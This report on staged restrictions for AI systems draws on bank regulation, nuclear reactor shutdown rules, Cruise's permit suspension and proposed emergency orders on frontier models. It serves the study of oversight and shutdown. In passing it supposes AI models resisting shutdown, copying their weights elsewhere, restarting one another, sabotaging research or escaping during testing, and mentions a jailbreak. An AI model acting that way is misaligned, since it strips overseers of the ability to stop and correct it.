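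Regulators often knew about a bank's problems before it failed. GAO found that over 80% of 252 failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for about 21 months. In many cases the regulators took no enforcement action, or waited until the last days before the failure. They had the legal power to do more. After a hearing, a regulator can treat a bank as if it were one category lower because of uncorrected problems with its loans, management, earnings or access to cash. But this power is discretionary, and officials who find it awkward to act against a profitable bank can easily wait for another quarter's figures.

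GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on something other than capital. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted to change the scheme, although they warned that much would depend on the details.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 while it was in the top capital category. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. If a bank intends to hold a bond until it matures, accounting rules let the bank keep recording the bond at roughly its purchase price, so most of the loss did not reduce Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital.

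Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, half of it in such bonds, and $8 billion in capital, for a leverage ratio of 8%. If the bonds have lost 15% of their market value, selling them would cost the bank $7.5 billion and leave it with $0.5 billion in capital. The bank is well capitalised by its leverage ratio, but it would be almost insolvent if enough depositors withdrew their money at once and forced it to sell the bonds.

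Silicon Valley Bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold bonds at a loss, and the next day its customers withdrew about $42 billion. Regulators closed it on 10 March. A scheme that gives a bank 45 days to write a plan could not have helped by then, even if the bank's capital ratio had been accurate.

Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed risk. In a later review, GAO found that the Federal Reserve lacked enforceable standards on governance and risk management, which a companion section of the 1991 law allows, and that this may have delayed more forceful action. After the 2008 crisis, Congress had also asked for a rule on earlier intervention, to take effect in January 2012, but the Federal Reserve had never finished it. Twelve years after GAO called for triggers other than capital, the automatic restrictions still depended on capital alone.

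### Reactors that must shut down by a certain hour

An American nuclear reactor's operating licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and the limits on temperature, pressure and leaks while the reactor runs. The licence also states how long the operator has to repair a fault, and how soon the reactor must reach each stage of shutdown if the repair takes too long, so the operator doesn't have to estimate how dangerous the fault is.

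A nuclear plant usually has two emergency diesel generators to power its pumps if the electricity grid fails. In the standard specifications for one common reactor design, a plant with one broken generator has 72 hours to repair it, though some plants have permission to take longer. If the generator fails a test at 8 a.m. on Monday and still doesn't work at 8 a.m. on Thursday, the operators must stop the chain reaction by 2 p.m. that day and cool the reactor to below about 93°C by 8 p.m. on Friday. If both generators break, the operators have two hours to get one working before the same shutdown begins.

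When the standard specifications have no specific instructions for a fault, they set a default timetable. All its deadlines count from the moment the operators enter that condition.

| Deadline | What the operators must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Begun preparing to shut down |
| 7 hours | Reached hot standby: the chain reaction has stopped, but the reactor is still hot |
| 13 hours | Reached hot shutdown: below about 177°C |
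| 37 hours | Reached cold shutdown: below about 93°C |

The deadlines allow for the risks of shutting down. Rapid cooling strains the metal, and the fuel still produces heat after the chain reaction stops, so the pumps have to keep running. A plant with a faulty pump may be safer at low power for a few hours than in a hurried shutdown.

The operators make these decisions without waiting for permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They can also generally return to normal operation without asking, once they have repaired the equipment and it has passed the required test. Inspectors check the records. Operators fix many faults within the allowed repair time, before a shutdown is necessary. The arrangement works because the decisions nearly always depend on a simple fact, such as whether a generator starts, and because engineers worked out the response years before the fault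 occurred.

### The action matrix

The NRC also rates each plant's performance, because a plant with working equipment can still be badly run. *Reactor Performance* (Lochbaum, 2024) describes the rating system the NRC adopted in 2000. Every quarter, the NRC combines its inspectors' findings with nearly two dozen indicators that plant owners submit, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Each result gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red. The colours determine the reactor's column in a five-column table called the "action matrix".

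A reactor in column 1 gets the ordinary amount of inspection. In columns 2 and 3, the NRC's regional office adds more, and in column 4 headquarters gets involved. One white result can move a reactor to column 2, and one red result can move it to column 4. Column 5 is for plants whose performance the NRC finds unacceptable. The NRC's *Action Matrix* lists responses ranging from meetings with managers to orders to shut a plant down. A reactor moves back towards column 1 after inspectors confirm that its owner has dealt with the causes of the bad results.

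This sequence is much gentler than the one for banks. Most of the steps add scrutiny, and a reactor in column 4 can still run at full power. In *Reactor Oversight Process*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry, considers the system an improvement on the previous one, which rated plants only about once every two years and did little about bad ratings except monitor the plants.

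The Union of Concerned Scientists still thinks plants take too long to recover. In its 2011 review of the first decade, the group calculated that nearly 20% of reactors had spent at least 40% of the time under heightened oversight. Its *Nuclear Safety Imperfection* reports that one reactor at Point Beach in Wisconsin spent 16 quarters, or four years, in column 4. Long stays may mean that extra inspection gives owners too little reason to hurry, or that the NRC refuses to accept superficial repairs. The length of a stay alone can't show which explanation is right.

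### Davis-Besse

The more serious failure was at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. All its results were green in the first quarter of 2002, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* points out that the ratings led the NRC to believe it was the best performer in the Midwest. In the same quarter, while the reactor was off for refuelling and inspection, workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through the reactor vessel's steel lid, which was about six inches thick. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held in the high-pressure water there.

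Davis-Besse's licence allowed the plant to lose up to 1 gallon of cooling water a minute from unidentified sources, and the measured loss was only a fraction of that. Rust-coloured deposits on the lid and air filters that kept clogging with rust were better clues to the leak, but the matrix had no indicator for them.

The NRC also nearly stopped the reactor earlier. Operators of similar plants had found cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid, and in late 2001 the NRC drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down and inspect its tubes by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February 2002. Cracks in Davis-Besse's tubes turned out to be the source of the leak.

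After the discovery, oversight was strict. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, and the NRC kept it under a special programme for troubled plants for 12 quarters. The programme replaced the ordinary ratings, so the NRC never formally put the plant in column 5. A targeted inspection, prompted by faults at other plants, had found the hole without any help from the matrix. AI auditors would likewise need time to follow up incidents at other developers.

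### What Cruise did not show the regulator

In 2023, California had no numerical trigger for restricting driverless cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how this limited the DMV's response in August 2023, when cars run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV considered taking the whole fleet off the road too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve the fleet voluntarily.

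On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), officials saw a video that ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage, and received it on 13 October.

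On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. It said the cars might not respond safely to an accident involving a pedestrian, and that the omission of footage had made it harder to judge how safe they were. The DMV didn't have to establish whether anyone had left out the footage on purpose, because the regulations allowed a suspension for any "act or omission" that made testing an unreasonable risk to the public.

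The order took effect immediately, and a request for a hearing would not have paused it. The police could impound any car Cruise operated in violation of it. To regain its permits, Cruise had to show that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies", a vague condition with no stated test, number or date. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirmed that suspensions have no set length. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

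The suspension clearly removed the immediate danger. Its severity is harder to assess, because Cruise had two separate problems. A software change might have corrected the car's behaviour within weeks, and Cruise could have used safety drivers in the meantime. The missing footage hurt Cruise's prospects more, because a regulator that relies on a company's data can't safely agree to a mild restriction if it doubts the data is complete.

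### California's narrower limits

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately, and Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026) lists the emergency response provisions as in force since 1 July. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must still meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements.

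California's DMV can now limit a fleet's size, operating area and hours, restrict the weather in which it drives, or require a person in each car. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists speed as a possible limit. If Waymo's cars began to misjudge flooded roads, the DMV could ban them from driving in heavy rain but let them run on dry days.

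Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the DMV must normally give 30 days' notice of a restriction, but it can act immediately against an imminent hazard. A company that objects to an immediate restriction has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The restriction stays in place meanwhile. The company submits data on how it has dealt with the fault, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

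One clause could make these powers less flexible than they look. After a restriction, a company must stop deploying the "affected" vehicles until the DMV has verified its account of how it addressed the fault. If the DMV read "affected" broadly, a ban on driving in heavy rain would suspend the whole fleet.

The rules set numerical thresholds mostly for expansion. A company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles, or heavy trucks for 500,000, at each stage before it moves to the next. Companies that carry passengers must also report every quarter how far their cars drove and how often one got stuck in traffic and needed a person to move it. The DMV could use these reports to restrict companies automatically, such as by shrinking a company's fleet if it exceeds a certain number of stuck cars per million miles, but the rules don't include such a measure.

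Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no set penalty. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the State Assembly's paper, the police have no clear way to check that the company has sent it. After the Cruise case, it seems strange to rely on the company to report its own violations.

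It is too early to say how well the new limits work. The DMV had acted against only two companies before it adopted them, and officials who hesitated to suspend a permit may be more willing to shorten a fleet's hours. However, restricting a fleet may not make each car safer. When Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet in August 2023, the cut reduced the number of cars on the road but did not change how each one behaved after a collision.

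### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson from banking is to measure something that changes before harm occurs. For the invoice-paying agent, the number of unauthorised payments is a late measure, like a bank's capital, because it rises only after money has gone to the wrong place. The regulator could also track how many bad payments employees stop in time, how many invoices come in formats the agent has never seen, and how many repairs are overdue.

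Early warnings are less reliable, though. GAO found that a large rise in bad loans (one standard deviation) increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%, so roughly 12 out of 13 such banks would survive the year. Restricting all of them would be expensive, so it is better for an early measure to trigger an inspection, as a white result does at a reactor, and to reserve restrictions for stronger evidence. GAO could also check its indicators against nearly 300 bank failures, whereas AI has had few serious incidents, and nobody knows yet which measurements would have predicted them.

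A restriction also needs a safe state for the system to enter, and this is easier to define for reactors than for driverless cars. Reactor engineers know what cold shutdown requires, but a driverless car can cause harm by stopping or pulling over. The Cruise car injured the pedestrian further because its software was moving it toward a safer position at the roadside. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Together they blocked the streets, though each stopped car may have been safe for its passengers. One emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold.

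The payments agent has a good safe state, because it can keep preparing payments while employees approve them. An AI system that defends a hospital's network may not have one, since switching it off could let attackers in. Developers can use the nuclear method here by deciding before release what response each fault requires, how many hours staff have to repair it, and which functions stop first. As the Waymo case shows, they would also have to rehearse shutting down many copies at once.

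Physical control carries over to AI least well. A reactor can't be moved, the police can tow a car, and regulators can take over a bank's offices and accounts. A developer that runs a model on its own servers also has strong control over it, and could withdraw a permission from every customer within minutes. But a model is a file that can be copied, and an order to the developer won't restrict copies that were stolen or made from published weights.

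Breaches are also harder to see with AI models than with driverless cars. After 24 October 2023, anyone in San Francisco who saw a Cruise car driving with nobody inside could have reported it. If a developer secretly kept using a restricted model for its own research, nobody outside the company would notice, so an auditor would need access to the server logs to check that the developer was complying.

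## How an AI system can be placed in restricted operation

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it without switching it off. It can watch the model more closely, stop accepting new users, have a person approve risky actions, or take away a tool such as the ability to send money. It can also limit the model to users it has vetted, go back to an older version, or stop its own staff from using the current one. These restrictions reduce different risks, so a regulator has to know roughly what went wrong before choosing one.

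### From closer monitoring to suspension

The table runs roughly from the mildest restriction for customers to the most severe.

| Restriction | Risk it reduces | What it costs users | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Harm that continues because nobody notices it | False alarms; less privacy | Stage a harmless violation and see whether an alert arrives |
| Freeze on new users or features | A fault spreading while the developer looks for its cause | Little for existing customers; new ones wait | Try to open an account; compare weekly user numbers and releases |
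| Human approval of consequential actions | Mistakes that are hard to reverse | Delay and staff time | Plant bad requests and count how many the reviewers stop |
| Removal of tools | Harm that needs a particular permission | Any work that depends on the tool | Try the tool from an ordinary account; read the permission settings |
| Vetted users only | Deliberate misuse by strangers | Most people lose access, including honest ones | Apply under an invented identity; check a sample of customer files |
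| Return to an earlier model | Faults that arrived with the new one | Newer abilities and repairs | Compare its answers with stored answers from the old model |
| Halt to internal use | Sabotage of research; escapes during testing | Nothing at first; later models arrive more slowly | Read server logs and records of computing use |
| Suspension | Nearly everything, unless copies run elsewhere | The whole service | Send a request to the public service; read the logs for the rest |

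Closer monitoring prevents harm only if somebody responds to an alert, so it suits faults that are rare and easy to reverse. If an agent can empty an account in two minutes and staff read alerts once an hour, the company will learn of the loss too late to prevent it. A freeze on new customers is also a mild restriction. If 200 companies already use a faulty agent, all 200 remain exposed, but no others start using it while engineers look for the cause.

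Human approval works well at first but gets weaker with repetition. If an agent makes 2 bad payments in every 1,000, its reviewers see 499 good ones for each bad one and may stop reading carefully. An auditor can measure this by planting fake invoices among the real ones. If the reviewers stop all 50 planted invoices, they probably miss no more than 6% of bad payments (3 divided by 50), provided the fakes are as hard to spot as real bad payments.

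Removing a tool restricts an AI system without anyone having to monitor it. An agent with no permission to send money can't send any, even if a fraudster fools it. The developer has to withdraw the permission on its servers, because a model that is only told not to use the tool may still use it. The auditor should also look for other ways the agent could send money, such as through a web browser that is still logged in to the bank.

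Limiting a model to vetted users helps against people who want to misuse it, but not against a model that misbehaves on its own. It also favours large organisations. A big bank can easily prove who it is and why it needs a model that finds security flaws, while a volunteer who maintains free software may struggle to.

An earlier model is a good fallback if the developer has kept it running and customers' software still works with it. But it has faults that the developer fixed in the newer one, and attackers have had longer to learn to get around its safeguards.

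Halting internal use may hurt the developer more than any restriction on customers, because its staff use the model to write code and build later models. It is also the hardest restriction to check, because outsiders cannot see any immediate effect.

### The payments agent after a failed audit

The invoice-paying agent stayed in operation through 2027 with a few repairs. Suppose its next yearly audit has worse results. The auditor finds 24 unauthorised actions in 10,000 tasks, or 2.4 per 1,000, when the limit is 1 per 1,000. The agent took 15 of these actions through a tool the company added in November, which lets it add new suppliers to the approved list. The company's monitoring software missed these 15 because it treated any supplier on the list as approved.

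A regulator with the necessary powers, or the company's bank under a contract, might then impose the following sequence.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | What the agent may do | What it must show next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | The auditor reports the 24 unauthorised actions | Prepare payments for an employee to approve, without the supplier tool or any new features | A repair by 13 March, then at most 4 unauthorised actions in 10,000 new tasks |
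| 27 March | The repaired agent takes 7 in 10,000 | No change | A second repair by 17 April, then the same test again |
| 1 May | It takes 3 in 10,000 | Pay established suppliers up to $5,000 by itself | Nine weeks of live payments within the limit |
| 3 July | The live results are good | Pay every invoice by itself, still without the supplier tool | No unauthorised additions in 3,000 attempts with the tool |
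| 28 August | The tool passes | Everything it did before | A pass in the next yearly audit |

The March result is below the limit, but the agent stays restricted because its true rate could still be about 1.3 per 1,000. The supplier tool is restored last and tested separately, so if the rate rises again in September, that tool will be the first thing to check.

Removing the tool in February wouldn't have been enough. The other nine unauthorised actions give a rate of 0.9 per 1,000, which is within the limit, but the true rate could be nearly 1.6. If the company handles 20,000 invoices a month, an unrestricted agent would take about 48 unauthorised actions a month. Removing the tool should cut this to 18, and reviewers who catch nine in ten of those would leave about two.

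Approving each payment takes two minutes, which adds up to 667 hours a month. At $40 an hour, this restriction costs the company about $27,000 a month. If the regulator suspended the agent instead, employees would spend eight minutes processing each invoice themselves, which would cost about $107,000 a month.

If the company missed the April deadline, the regulator could order it to go back to the model it used until June 2027. That model took 0.4 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks when the auditor last tested it, but a big supplier has redesigned its invoices since then, so the auditor would have to retest the model. If neither model passed by 1 June, the regulator would suspend the agent.

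### How developers limited access in 2026

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk, in stages. In August it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model to vetted organisations first in September, which frustrated other users. By 8 September, OpenAI was rolling Astra out in ChatGPT, according to WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026).

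The release began on 3 September, so the vetted stage lasted at most five days. This gave defenders a small head start. A software company might fix a serious flaw in that time, but many hospitals and local councils take weeks to install a fix. After that, OpenAI relied mainly on controlling what Astra would do rather than who could use it.

A company can tightly restrict access to a model and release a limited version to the public. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic tightly limited access to Mythos 5 because of cybersecurity fears, and in June widely released Fable 5, a limited version. Ordinary customers get most of the benefit without waiting for vetting, but somebody may find a way around the public version's limits and get some of the abilities the company meant to hold back.

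An advantage of these restrictions is that a developer can impose them at once, without a hearing or a court case, but it can also lift them at once. OpenAI decided for itself when Astra was ready for a wider release, and no law required an outside auditor to agree.

Limits on release also don't restrict internal use. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was involved even though it hadn't been released. OpenAI's August pause did cover internal work, but only work that didn't meet the new security rules.

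### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce impose almost any restriction in the first table, but only to address an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. It could apply only to certain people, purposes or channels of access, or only while a stated safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could restrict a model's hacking abilities to approved users until the developer installs a better filter.

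An IVO that decides a very large developer's model poses such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary has no deadline for acting on a referral and can also act without one. Suppose the bill becomes law and the Secretary serves an order on 1 March 2028.

1. Before that date, the Secretary normally has to warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the developer gets its chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.
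2. On 1 March the provisional order takes effect. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
3. If it asks on 11 March, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons.
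5. A final order issued on 12 April lapses on 11 July, after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

A provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner, so a developer may be able to shorten the process by asking for a hearing immediately. The Secretary can't simply issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

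Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The developer can apply at any time to have all or part of the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. This is a considerable improvement on an open-ended suspension, such as the one California imposed on Cruise. However, the Secretary could still write vague criteria, such as "adequate safeguards", where an auditor would want a specific test and a passing score.

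The order would normally cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't evade it by fine-tuning and renaming the model. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years.

Before a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims. Once the order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge decides otherwise, and the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

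Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, objects that an order to stop development could ruin a small company before any review ends, because investors and engineers would leave. Any developer subject to such an order has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it is not tiny, but it may still depend on its next round of funding. Earlier court review would help, as the newsletter suggests. A partial restriction would also help, because a young company might survive 45 days if it could keep serving existing customers, but not if it had to stop serving everyone.

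The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, though congressional committees would receive a copy of each within three days. Customers would probably notice a suspension, but a restriction on internal use could remain secret for weeks.

### European, judicial and Californian alternatives

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already use a broader power to require a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it, where the Commission considers this necessary and appropriate. As the Act defines these terms for AI systems, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also requires the provider to take back, take out of service or disable systems that customers already have. For a model on the provider's own servers, a recall amounts to switching it off.

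The Commission doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, so it could act against a weak filter that the US Secretary of Commerce would have to tolerate. But its power concerns the market, so it is much less clear that the Commission could stop a developer's own researchers from working with an unreleased model, particularly while people disagree about how far the Act covers testing.

Anthropic's draft bill would make restrictions harder to impose. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft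 bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that even if the Commerce Department found such a risk, it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop the model.

A federal court can issue a temporary order within a day or so. But few judges know much about AI, and the department would have to assemble persuasive evidence about a model it doesn't run. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It does seem weaker, at least in how quickly the government could act.

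California has so far concentrated on whether a shutdown would work. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, sought advice on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and having an IVO continually check that it works. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order doesn't itself require a switch, and that in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly and completely.

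According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the experts' November report recommends that developers work with cloud companies on procedures for stopping training runs, disabling agents and restricting access. Wiblin says developers would also have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting it or copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider getting hold of the controls.

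An evaluator could run a surprise drill to test whether a developer can stop its AI agents when ordered to. Suppose 4,990 of the developer's 5,000 running agents stop within ten minutes of the order. It would be most useful to learn why the other ten kept running. They might be on a forgotten server, or another agent might have restarted them.

State officials could order a shutdown themselves if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. UA.News reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate after each order. According to CalMatters, the power is for cases in which a company refuses to act.

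The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists another proposed power, to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. A cap could restrict internal use without stopping it. If a developer used 40% of its computing power for research by AI agents, the state might limit that share to 20%. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel the work to avoid the cap, so an auditor would have to check what the computers were actually doing.

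| | Status in December 2026 | Who decides | What they must find | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | The provider can challenge it afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill before Congress | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Ordinary review only after a final order |
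| Anthropic's draft | Circulated in October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of large-scale harm from one of three causes | A judge decides before any restriction |
| California's proposal | Recommendation to legislators | State officials | An imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control | The order applies during review unless a court suspends it |

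### The directive of June 2026

The US government has already used export controls to force a developer to take models offline. Aydoğan Ağlarcı reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026) that on the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. CNA says the suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

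An order aimed at some users therefore became a suspension for all of them. Auditors should check in advance that a developer can carry out the milder restrictions a regulator might order, such as blocking one group of customers or switching off one tool. Otherwise a suspension may be the only practical option in an emergency.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Officials had told it about one narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could do the same. If so, the order took a service away from a great many people and did little for security. But this is Anthropic's account, and it had an interest in playing down the evidence.

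The directive also came during a political dispute. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump had then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, which filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the June directive was retaliatory. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations but must insulate these decisions from "impulse and political favoritism".

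The FRONTIER Act would make an abusive order harder to sustain, because the Secretary would have to give reasons, defend them at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and make a new finding every 90 days to keep the order in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also stresses that no other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill applies this limit even to the president. However, an administration could still use export controls again by claiming a different concern, such as espionage.

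Requiring a judge's approval would better protect developers against a hostile administration, but it would also delay restrictions on a dangerous model, at least until the department had built its case. A reasonable compromise might let officials impose a restriction for about a week and require a judge to approve anything longer.

### Late orders, essential services and copied weights

Emergency powers can easily come too late. If an IVO realises on the second day of an attack that a model is out of control, and takes its full 72 hours to prepare the referral, the Secretary hears about it on the fifth day. The agents in the Hugging Face attack needed less than a week, so even an immediate order would have achieved little.

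The delay could be longer under Anthropic's draft. CNA says that evaluators would have to report within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so an evaluator who discovers a danger halfway through a ten-week assessment might not have to report it for another five weeks. Most evaluators would surely report it sooner, and lawmakers could fix the wording with one line.

California's report recommends shortening the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. This would help, but a developer's own staff will usually know about an incident first. An engineer on the night shift should therefore have the authority to stop a test without waiting for an executive or a state official.

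Stopping a model can also cause harm. If 300 hospitals use a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, suspending it at 5 p.m. on a Friday could injure patients over the weekend. An order under the federal bill could avoid this by letting the hospitals keep that one function while everyone else loses access. Hospitals should also practise switching to another model or to manual checks. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers who had prepared for a switch could use those instead. Without such preparation, officials will find it hardest to restrict the models that people depend on most, regardless of the audit results.

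Published weights are the hardest case because nobody can recall them. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and an attacker needs only one. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them, but not a stranger running a copy at home. Officials could ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, which would inconvenience attackers but not stop those with their own computers. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

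Restrictions on an open-weight model have to come before the developer publishes the weights. A regulator could require an outside assessment before publication and set a stricter threshold than for a model on the developer's servers, because the regulator won't be able to correct a mistake later.
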